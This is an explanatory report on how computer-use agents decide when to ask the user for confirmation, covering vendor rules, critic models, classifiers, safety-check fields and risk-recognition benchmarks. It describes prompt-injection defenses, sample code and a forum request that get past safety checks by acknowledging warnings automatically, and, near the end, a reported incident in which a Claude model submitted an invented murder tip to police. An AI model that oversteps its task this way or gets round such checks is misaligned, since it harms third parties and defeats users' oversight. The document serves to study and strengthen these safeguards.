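But some rules don't follow from any of these. OpenAI always requires a confirmation before the agent unsubscribes from notifications, even though the user can usually undo this. Uploading a file needs only prior approval, although the user may never be able to recall the copy. OpenAI also wants the user to take over for the final step of a password change, but lets the agent change the computer's own password after a confirmation.

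OpenAI's rule for CAPTCHAs is also odd. Solving one rarely harms the user, and the user's approval doesn't help the site's owner, who wants to keep bots out. An age check makes a claim about the user and may matter legally, yet OpenAI's rule for it is less strict. OpenAI could be trying to protect websites' interests, which would also explain why it puts bypassing a paywall in its strictest category.

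Reversibility doesn't explain Claude's ban on purchases, since a customer can return shoes but can't always recall a message. Anthropic may be concerned about fraud or liability. A developer therefore can't work out a vendor's list from general principles, and a gateway needs explicit rules for the actions its users care about.

### Permission by application

All these lists require someone to recognise that a click pays, sends or deletes. Desktop agents also have the user approve whole applications, a cruder control that avoids this difficulty.

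According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user for approval when it first needs an application. The prompt shows which application Claude is requesting, whether it also needs clipboard access, and how many other applications it will hide while it works. The approval lasts for one session. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a similar prompt, but the user can choose "Always allow", which also applies to later tasks.

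The two agents have different limits on a Mac:

| Application | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Can only look | Can use it after approval |
| Terminal | Can click but not type | Can't use it |
| Finder, the file manager | Full control after a warning | Can use it after approval |
| System Settings | Full control after a warning | Can use it after approval, but can't log in as an administrator or approve security prompts |

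Claude's warnings describe the access that the approval grants. The warning for Finder is "Can read or write any file", which is more informative than the application's name.

A gateway can enforce these permissions without working out what a click will do. To apply the browser rule, it only needs to know which application would receive the click. But one approval covers very different actions. A user who lets an agent read messages in an email program has also let it open the window that contains "Send" and "Delete". Limiting an agent to clicks doesn't guarantee safety either, because clicking "Run" in a programming tool can start a program.

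An action in one application can also have effects in another. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* gives the example of a link in an email that opens in Chrome, even though the user hasn't given Claude access to Chrome. Anthropic can stop Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it can't stop the link from opening, and the link may already have contacted another site by then.

According to this guide, investment and cryptocurrency apps are also blocked by default, while under the guide to Claude Code, Claude can view trading platforms. In separate safety advice, Anthropic warns that Claude's control of the screen lacks the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools.

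### Who decides that an action needs a person?

The agent can recognise when a person should decide and write a question instead of proposing a click. Google provides a sample instruction for this, and OpenAI offers similar text for developers to adapt. This method needs no extra software, and the agent already has the task and the screen as input. But if the agent misunderstands what "Continue" will do, it may click it without asking.

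The developer's code can also decide whether an action runs. OpenAI's toolkit calls a function written by the developer before an action runs. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent has to create a visitor badge for Mira. The function allows the agent to type only "Mira" in the name field and to click only "Create badge". The function is named "confirm", but no person confirms anything in the example. The code applies fixed rules, which are reliable because the developer also wrote the page.

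On the open web, vendors add a second model. Chrome's is called the User Alignment Critic. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the process:

1. The main Gemini model reads the page and proposes an action.
2. The critic receives some data about the proposed action, but not the unfiltered content of the page. It judges whether the action serves the user's goal.
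3. If the critic approves, the agent can go ahead. If it rejects the action, it gives the main model feedback, and the main model makes a new plan. After repeated rejections, the main model can return control to the user.

The critic doesn't read the page, so a prompt injection there can't reach it directly. But the critic would probably approve a click on "Continue" even for the customer with one-click payment, because the click seems to serve the user's goal of finding the total. Parker doesn't specify which details of an action the critic receives. If they include the button's label, the page's author still controls a few words of the critic's input.

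The critic can veto an action, but Chrome uses separate checks to decide when to ask the user. It asks before the agent visits any site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical sites. It also asks before Google Password Manager signs in for the agent, which never sees the password. Chrome has to recognise purchases and messages from context, so Parker promises only that the agent "will try to pause" for them. Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use during a task. Google still presented the critic as part of auto browse in 2026.

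Anthropic's Auto mode uses a classifier in a similar role. According to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the classifier compares each action with the user's original request and blocks any that don't match. Claude then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking permission for every step.

In Anthropic's tests, 3.8% of the prompt injections that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded without additional safeguards. When Anthropic added the classifier and a scan of web content for attacks, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. This is good evidence that the combination resists known kinds of attack. It doesn't show how often the classifier would catch a mistake the model makes without being attacked, such as clicking "Continue" because it wrongly expects a review page to open.

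### safety_decision and pending_safety_checks

The interfaces for developers report warnings in special fields that accompany the proposed action. Google's field is called safety_decision. OpenAI's interface uses pending_safety_checks, which Microsoft also offers to its customers. The table describes them as Google's and Microsoft's guides do:

| | safety_decision | pending_safety_checks |
|---|---|---|
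| What the system examines | The proposed action | The screenshot and, if the application provides it, the web address |
| Possible results | Allowed, confirmation required or blocked | Malicious instructions, irrelevant site or sensitive site |
| How the application responds | It sets safety_acknowledgement to true | It returns each warning in acknowledged_safety_checks |

Google's system is meant to assess the action itself, so it could flag a click on "Continue" as part of a shop checkout. None of Microsoft's three checks detects purchases, so the same click can place an order without a warning if the shop is an ordinary site that fits the task and contains no malicious text. If the application doesn't send the web address, neither of the two site checks works.

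Google's field has no value for a takeover, although one of Google's policies requires takeovers for cookie banners. Google suggests that developers add their own function, which the agent calls to return control to the user and explain why. In Google's example, the developer names this function yield_to_user and removes the ordinary click from the agent's list of actions.

For sensitive sites, Microsoft recommends that the application check that the user is actively watching, instead of asking the user about a single action. Operator had a "watch mode" of this kind, which paused automatically on some sites, such as email services, if the user became inactive or moved to another page.

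In Microsoft's sample program, the application asks the user about a warning, performs the click, takes a screenshot, and then sends the screenshot and the acknowledgement together. Google's sample also returns the acknowledgement with the result of the action. The vendor's server therefore receives the user's approval only after the click. It can refuse to continue the task, but it can't undo the click's effects, such as a placed order. Only the developer's program, or a gateway behind it, can stop the flagged click.

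### Asking just before the final step

OpenAI and Google both tell agents to do the harmless work before asking for confirmation. For example, to send money, an agent that follows Google's instruction opens the payment page, enters the recipient and the amount, and asks before it clicks "Send".

Waiting to ask until just before the click lets the user check the actual recipient and amount instead of a plan to find them. If the agent gives up halfway, the user never has to answer a question. Waiting also leaves less time for the price or the page to change between the question and the click.

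The exception is private information. OpenAI wants the agent to ask before typing it, while Google's sample has the agent fill in the whole form before asking. A developer who combines the two guides has to choose which one to follow for each field.

Some products also ask for approval at the start. Chrome shows a plan and waits for the user to click "Start Task". An older version of Claude's side panel similarly shows a plan listing the websites Claude intends to use, but the newer version doesn't. Early approval helps limit where an agent may go, but it can't replace a later request, because nobody knows the final price at the start.

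When a model returns a batch of actions, OpenAI advises developers to stop before the first one that needs confirmation. Suppose the actions are to type a gift message, click "Save message" and click "Place order". The application can run the first two while the third waits for the user to confirm. If the user declines, the application has to tell the model which actions ran. Otherwise the model might proceed as if the order had gone through, or type the gift message again.

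This approach depends on the agent knowing which step is final. Most of the shop's customers place the order by clicking "Place order" on the next page, but for the customer with one-click payment, "Continue" buys the shoes, so an agent that waits for the last page will be too late.

### What the question should contain

OpenAI wants an agent that asks for confirmation to explain the action, the risk and how it will make the change. If the agent is asking to share data, it should name the data, the recipient and the purpose.

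The vendors' examples don't always meet this standard. In Google's sample warning, the explanation for a click is "Must check check-box". The user can't tell from this whether checking the box accepts a contract or signs them up for a newsletter. Microsoft's sample warning mentions instructions that may cause "malicious or unauthorized actions", but doesn't include their text or location. Its sample program then displays "Do you want to proceed? (y/n)", and prints the proposed click only after the user agrees. Before agreeing, the user sees at most a summary of the model's reasoning.

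Operator asked better questions. In one example, it had selected all the emails with a certain label and asked whether to delete them. The user knew the action and the label, and could look at the selected emails on the screen. The question should also have included the number of emails, because "all" might mean 2 or 2,000.

On the shop page, a gateway can't tell whether the customer has one-click payment, so its question should include that uncertainty: "Click 'Continue' at the checkout? If you have one-click payment, this may buy the shoes for $80." The user needs to know whether they have one-click payment to answer, and they may remember. Asking only "Click 'Continue'?" would give them almost no information.

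### What the model sees during a takeover

In Chrome, the user clicks "Take over task", performs the step, and then clicks "Give back task" or "Resume". In Claude Code, pressing Esc stops the current action, brings back the hidden applications and returns control to the user. Claude Code doesn't pass this keypress on to other applications, so a prompt injection can't use it to dismiss a dialog.

An agent that a developer builds with OpenAI's interface sees only the page text and screenshots that the developer's application sends. The developer has to make the application stop sending them during the takeover so that the user can type a new password without sending it to the model. A program that records the screen every second, or a gateway that logs every keystroke, would record the password. The first screenshot after the takeover can also reveal a secret, such as a one-time code that is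 still visible.

Google's help page says that Google Password Manager signs in without giving Gemini the password. This is safer than a takeover in which the user types the password on a page the model may be able to see. The help page doesn't say whether Gemini still receives the web page while the user has control.

After a takeover, the agent doesn't know whether the user paid, changed the basket or decided not to buy anything. In its sample instruction, Google tells the agent to get the latest screen before continuing after a confirmation, and the same precaution makes sense after a takeover. If the screen doesn't show whether the payment went through, the application should ask the user, since an agent that guesses wrongly could pay twice.

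The gateway also has to identify whether each input event comes from the user or the agent. During a takeover, it should let the user's clicks through and block any that the agent still sends. It can't always rely on timing to tell them apart, because on recent Macs Claude can work in background windows while the user works in others.

### What happens if the developer skips the check

The vendors' rules protect the user only if the developer's program enforces them. OpenAI tells developers that instructions to the model don't replace controls in the program. Similarly, Anthropic tells Claude about limits on the agent's actions, but its server doesn't enforce them. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* says that the program that runs the browser should, for example, refuse any address with a prefix other than http or https, such as "file:".

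By default, Anthropic scans screenshots for prompt injections and has Claude check suspicious instructions with the user, unless the developer asks the company's support team to turn this off. Google's scan is off until the developer turns it on.

Copying a vendor's sample code doesn't guarantee that a person will be asked to approve risky actions. Google's main example of a complete agent loop performs every click without checking safety_decision. A later example adds a function that is supposed to ask the user but only prints the warning and returns "CONTINUE", so a developer who used it unchanged would automatically approve every flagged action. By contrast, one of OpenAI's examples stops whenever a safety check is pending, and OpenAI advises developers to add an approval step only when their application can handle it.

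Developers also have a practical reason to automate the answer. A developer building a Windows agent reports in *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the interface sometimes returned an error when the agent tried to click an icon, because the application hadn't acknowledged a warning about possible malicious instructions. The developer asked how to make the agent ignore the check and continue. To acknowledge a warning in the format that Microsoft documents, the program only has to copy the warning's ID, code and message into its next request, whether or not a person has read the warning.

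## How reliably do models recognise the actions that need a person?

A rule such as "ask before paying" works only if something recognises that the next click will make a payment. On the open web this is usually a model, either the agent itself or a second model that judges the agent's actions. The model's recall is the share of actions needing a person that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags by mistake. A gateway's developer needs both figures, because a model that flagged every click would have perfect recall but be useless. Published tests often give only recall.

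### WebGuard's risk labels

Zheng and colleagues released WebGuard in July 2025. It contains 4,939 actions from 193 websites in 22 domains, or types of site. Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each site looking for actions that change something, and gave each action one of three labels:

| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Changes nothing that lasts | Following a link, using a search bar |
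| Low risk | Minor, reversible and affects only the user | Logging out, changing the language, adding an item to a cart |
| High risk | Significant or irreversible, or may affect other people or have legal or financial consequences | Sending an email, deleting an account, booking a test drive |

Annotators who couldn't tell what a button would do could press it and then correct the label. Some labels therefore use information that a gateway doesn't have before the click. About 22% of the actions are high-risk, far more than in ordinary browsing, because the annotators were looking for actions with effects.

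The models received the page's address, the definitions of the three levels, and either a screenshot with a box around the target or the accessibility tree with the target's HTML. Their instructions were to judge the action by itself, without considering the risk of the overall task.

Zheng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 1,982 of the actions and kept the rest for testing. The table shows the percentage of high-risk actions that each model recognised from screenshots. Sites are "familiar" if they appear in the training set and "new" otherwise.

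| Model | Little-visited sites | New types of site | New sites of a familiar type | Familiar sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.0 | 39.0 | 47.5 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.0 | 66.3 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.0 | 38.1 | 51.2 | 46.2 |
| o3 | 31.2 | 38.7 | 50.8 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 14.0 | 22.3 | 21.1 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained | 86.0 | 66.8 | 90.2 | 83.2 |

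Across all the test sites, training raised the small model's accuracy from 37% to 80% and its recall on high-risk actions from 20% to 76%. The trained model did worst on social and entertainment sites, which the researchers had left out of the training set, and missed a third of the high-risk actions there. After training, an even smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, caught at least as many high-risk actions on all four test sets, so a company wouldn't need a large model to judge actions this way.

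GPT-4o mini had the best recall of the untrained models, but it correctly labelled only 6.5% to 22% of the low-risk actions. It probably labelled many of them high-risk, which would lead to a lot of needless questions. WebGuard doesn't publish a false-alarm rate, so we can't say how many it mislabelled this way.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason at length before answering, it generally classified more actions correctly but recognised fewer of the high-risk ones.

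Without training, the models were usually more accurate with the accessibility tree than with a screenshot. After training, the screenshot version of the 7-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the accessibility-tree version on all four sets. The two versions caught about the same share of high-risk actions, so the screenshots mainly helped to classify the less risky ones.

Some errors were false alarms caused by the context of an action or the text on a button. One model rated a checkbox on a US passport application as low-risk, though ticking it only acknowledged a notice and could be undone. Another rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk, though it only led to the next page of a booking. On the invented shop page, a model that rated "Continue" as high-risk would be wrong for nineteen customers and right for the one with one-click payment. WebGuard can't represent that difference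 because it gives each recorded action a single risk label.

Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% recall too low for payments and legal commitments, since one risky action in 20 would get through. None of the models came close to meeting that standard on every set, but all of them date from 2025 or earlier, and there seem to be no published WebGuard results for models released in 2026.

### How far people agree about phone actions

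WebGuard's labels depend on annotators being able to settle how risky an action is. *From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of phone apps, measured how often people agree. It used workshops with 12 experts to sort the ways an action can matter into 10 general categories, divided into 35 specific ones. The general categories cover the user's purpose, the effects on the interface, the user and other people, and how easily the user can reverse the action. They also cover what remains after a reversal, what happens if the user repeats the action, whether the effect depends on outside conditions, whether the user can check that the action worked, and how long the effect lasts.

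The experts found reversibility more complicated than they had expected. A messaging app may let the sender withdraw a message for only two minutes. An order is easy to cancel until the shop sends it, and after that the customer has to return it. Even a successful cancellation can leave something behind, such as a confirmation email.

Fifteen people then recorded 250 tasks in phone apps, choosing things they wouldn't want an agent to do alone. Annotators set aside 41 incomplete recordings and rated the remaining 209 on a scale that corresponds closely to a gateway's choices:

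| Impact | What the annotator would want | Share of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The agent acts alone | 26.8% |
| Moderate | A confirmation or summary first | 49.3% |
| Significant | To perform the action personally | 23.9% |

Two people labelled each recording. They agreed on the overall level of impact 95% of the time, but on reversibility only 55.5% and on the user's purpose only 51.6%. A policy that sends every irreversible action to a person therefore depends on a judgement that trained people often disagree about.

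The 95% figure may also overstate agreement on the overall level. The annotators also labelled more than 1,300 recordings from two older collections, and rated nearly all of the usable ones as minimal. If the figure includes those, most of the decisions were easy. Zhang and colleagues also found that annotators who agreed about an action's effects could still disagree about whether its impact was moderate or significant, which in a gateway determines whether the action needs a confirmation or a takeover.

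The researchers tested five models with four kinds of prompt. The best score for the overall level was 58.37%, from a version of GPT-4 that received screenshots, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. Always answering "moderate" would have scored 49.3%, and only 6 of the 20 combinations of model and prompt did better. Many of the errors were overestimates. GPT-4, for example, gave the highest rating to clearing a calculator history that was already empty.

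These models are too old to show what a current judge can do. The disagreement among people is more likely to last, and it limits what any test can measure, because a model can't match two annotators who disagree about whether an action is reversible.

### Tests of newer models

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested later models on 324 human-labelled desktop actions. Each model received the user's instruction, a screenshot, the accessibility tree and the proposed action, but not the action's stated purpose. It had to decide whether the action was allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe.

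"Unsafe" is narrower here than "high-risk" is in WebGuard. It covers harmful side effects beyond what the task requires, such as deleting other files or granting access too widely. Sending an email the user asked for would be allowed, even though a vendor's rules might require confirmation.

| Judge | Labels correct | Unsafe actions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 79.9% | About 70% |
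| GPT-5.1 | 63.3% | About 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2% | 48% |
| DeAction, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58% | 21% |

The approximate figures follow from other scores in the paper. The same scores imply that Gemini wrongly blocked about 3 of the 80 allowed actions (roughly 4%) and let through about 24 of the 244 it should have stopped. That second result is better than its 70% score on unsafe actions suggests, because the system still blocks an unsafe action when the judge mistakes it for an unrelated one.

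Ning and colleagues built a guardrail called DeAction, which was right 84% of the time on their own collection of misaligned actions. Its accuracy fell to 58% on new data, which suggests that a judge's results on its developers' test may overstate how well it will do elsewhere.

The hardest actions to judge came from ordinary tasks in which the researchers had changed the computer's contents to create a hazard. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser's history also contains visits to other sites. Deleting everything finishes the task quickly but destroys records the user wanted to keep. On 58 actions from such tasks, Gemini's accuracy was 50%, and the best of the four judges reached 56.9%.

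Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then had Gemini check an agent's proposals during 45 of these tasks. Without Gemini, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With Gemini, it also completed 28 safely, but 15 were unsafe and 2 ended early because Gemini kept rejecting the agent's proposals. Gemini made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had been safe without it. With so few tasks, this is weak evidence of any benefit.

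OSGuard's models are also from 2025. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) tests some 2026 models, but on tool calls instead of clicks. Out of 868 safe actions, Claude Opus 4.8 blocked 12 (1.4%), GPT-5.6 Terra blocked 13 (1.5%), Claude Sonnet 5 blocked 21 (2.4%) and GPT-5.6 Luna blocked 40 (4.6%). These false-alarm rates are low, but they don't show how many dangerous actions the models caught. A tool call also names its operation, so it should be easier to judge than a click on "Continue".

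An older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, blocked 241 of the safe actions. Of these, 239 were among the 321 safe actions that contained a particular marker, and only 2 were among the 547 that didn't. A judge's false-alarm rate can therefore depend heavily on one feature of its input, so a company would need to measure the rate on its own applications.

### What OpenAI measured for Operator

When OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025, it tested the agent on 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action. Operator asked for confirmation an average of 92% of the times it needed to. OpenAI doesn't give separate figures for the categories, so Operator might, for example, have asked before nearly every payment but often deleted calendar events without asking.

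The system card also gives no rate of needless confirmations, so the 92% doesn't show whether Operator could tell which actions were risky or simply asked often. In another test, Operator refused 45% of harmless requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, which is some evidence of general caution. But that test used chat requests, and a model that tends to refuse requests doesn't necessarily tend to ask for confirmation.

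OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. With 92% recall, they could only do that if users noticed almost every mistake when Operator asked them to confirm an action. Users sometimes miss mistakes, as when the investor approved an order without noticing the four cartons of eggs.

Operator was supposed to refuse some tasks, such as banking transactions, because they were too risky to allow even with the user's confirmation. It refused 94% of such tasks in a set of artificial examples. A separate monitor looked for prompt injections on the screen and paused the agent if it found one. The monitor caught 99% of 77 attempts and flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.3%.

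That gives both recall and a false-alarm rate, but for detecting attacks, not for recognising payments or deletions. The recall also depends on which attacks are already known. OpenAI raised it from 79% to 99% in one day after a test session uncovered new attacks, so another new kind of attack could lower it again.

When OpenAI offered the model to outside developers in March 2025, its testers looked for missed confirmations there too. OpenAI reported that the safeguards helped but that mistakes were still possible, and it did not give a rate. All these figures are for the early 2025 version of Operator, whose model was built on GPT-4o, and later agents could be much better or worse.

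### Twenty consequential clicks in a thousand

If consequential clicks are rare, the user gets many needless questions even when the judge is good. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 clicks, of which 20 are consequential. A judge with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate catches 18 of them and misses 2. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless clicks. The user answers 67 questions, of which only 18 (27%) are about consequential clicks.

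In general, if b is the share of clicks that are consequential, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of questions that matter is:

rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b))

If only 5 of the 1,000 clicks are consequential, the same judge still interrupts the user unnecessarily about 50 times, and only 8% of its questions are about consequential clicks. With 20 consequential clicks, the false-alarm rate must be no higher than about 1.8% for at least half the questions to be about consequential clicks. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra had lower false-alarm rates than that on tool calls.

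The 20 in 1,000 is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one. Annotators for Zhang and colleagues found at least moderate impact in 7.8% of the tasks they rated from AndroidControl and 1.86% of those from MoTIF, the two older collections. The share of individual clicks would be lower, because a task usually takes several clicks. But both collections consist mostly of browsing and searching, and an agent that handles someone's email would make more consequential clicks.

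The next table keeps the 20 consequential clicks and uses measured recall. The decimals are averages over many sets of 1,000 clicks.

| Judge | Recall | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator at launch | 92% | 18.4 | 1.6 |
| Trained WebGuard model, all test sites | 76% | 15.2 | 4.8 |
| Trained WebGuard model, new types of site | 66.8% | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o, new types of site | 39% | 7.8 | 12.2 |

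If every judge in the table had a false-alarm rate of 5%, each would also interrupt the user needlessly 49 times, because at a fixed rate that count depends only on the number of harmless clicks. The judges' actual false-alarm rates are unknown.

If each miss were independent, a judge with 92% recall would have a 57% chance of missing at least one of ten consequential actions. But a model that misreads a shop's button once will probably misread it again, so the misses may be concentrated on a few sites. Failing to ask for confirmation does harm only if the user would have said no. Someone who has asked for a pair of shoes may not mind if the agent buys the right pair without asking.

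A gateway can catch more risky actions by lowering its threshold for asking the user. Zheng and colleagues let users choose whether low-risk actions also trigger a question, which would catch a high-risk action that the model mislabelled as low-risk. But low-risk actions make up nearly half of WebGuard, and the user would have to approve actions such as adding an item to a cart.

### A false tip to the police

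Users notice needless questions immediately, but they may never learn about an action the agent should have asked about. A developer who adjusts a judge in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it ask less often, whether or not its recall is good enough.

An agent's unwanted action can go unnoticed for weeks. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched a description, though the page contained none. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic didn't discover the incident until 28 September, 72 days later.

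Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a detailed account of the incident, mentions no judge or confirmation step, so the incident doesn't count as a judge failing to recognise an action that needed a person. The account also doesn't specify whether Claude clicked the form's button or sent the form with a script.

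The clearer failure was in the instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. Claude left the name and contact fields empty. A judge that applied these instructions literally could have approved the tip, while one that followed OpenAI's rule on sending and posting would have asked a person.

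Anthropic has since built tools that, in its tests, blocked all the cases in its report. Because Anthropic already knew about those cases, the result doesn't show how many new ones the tools would block.
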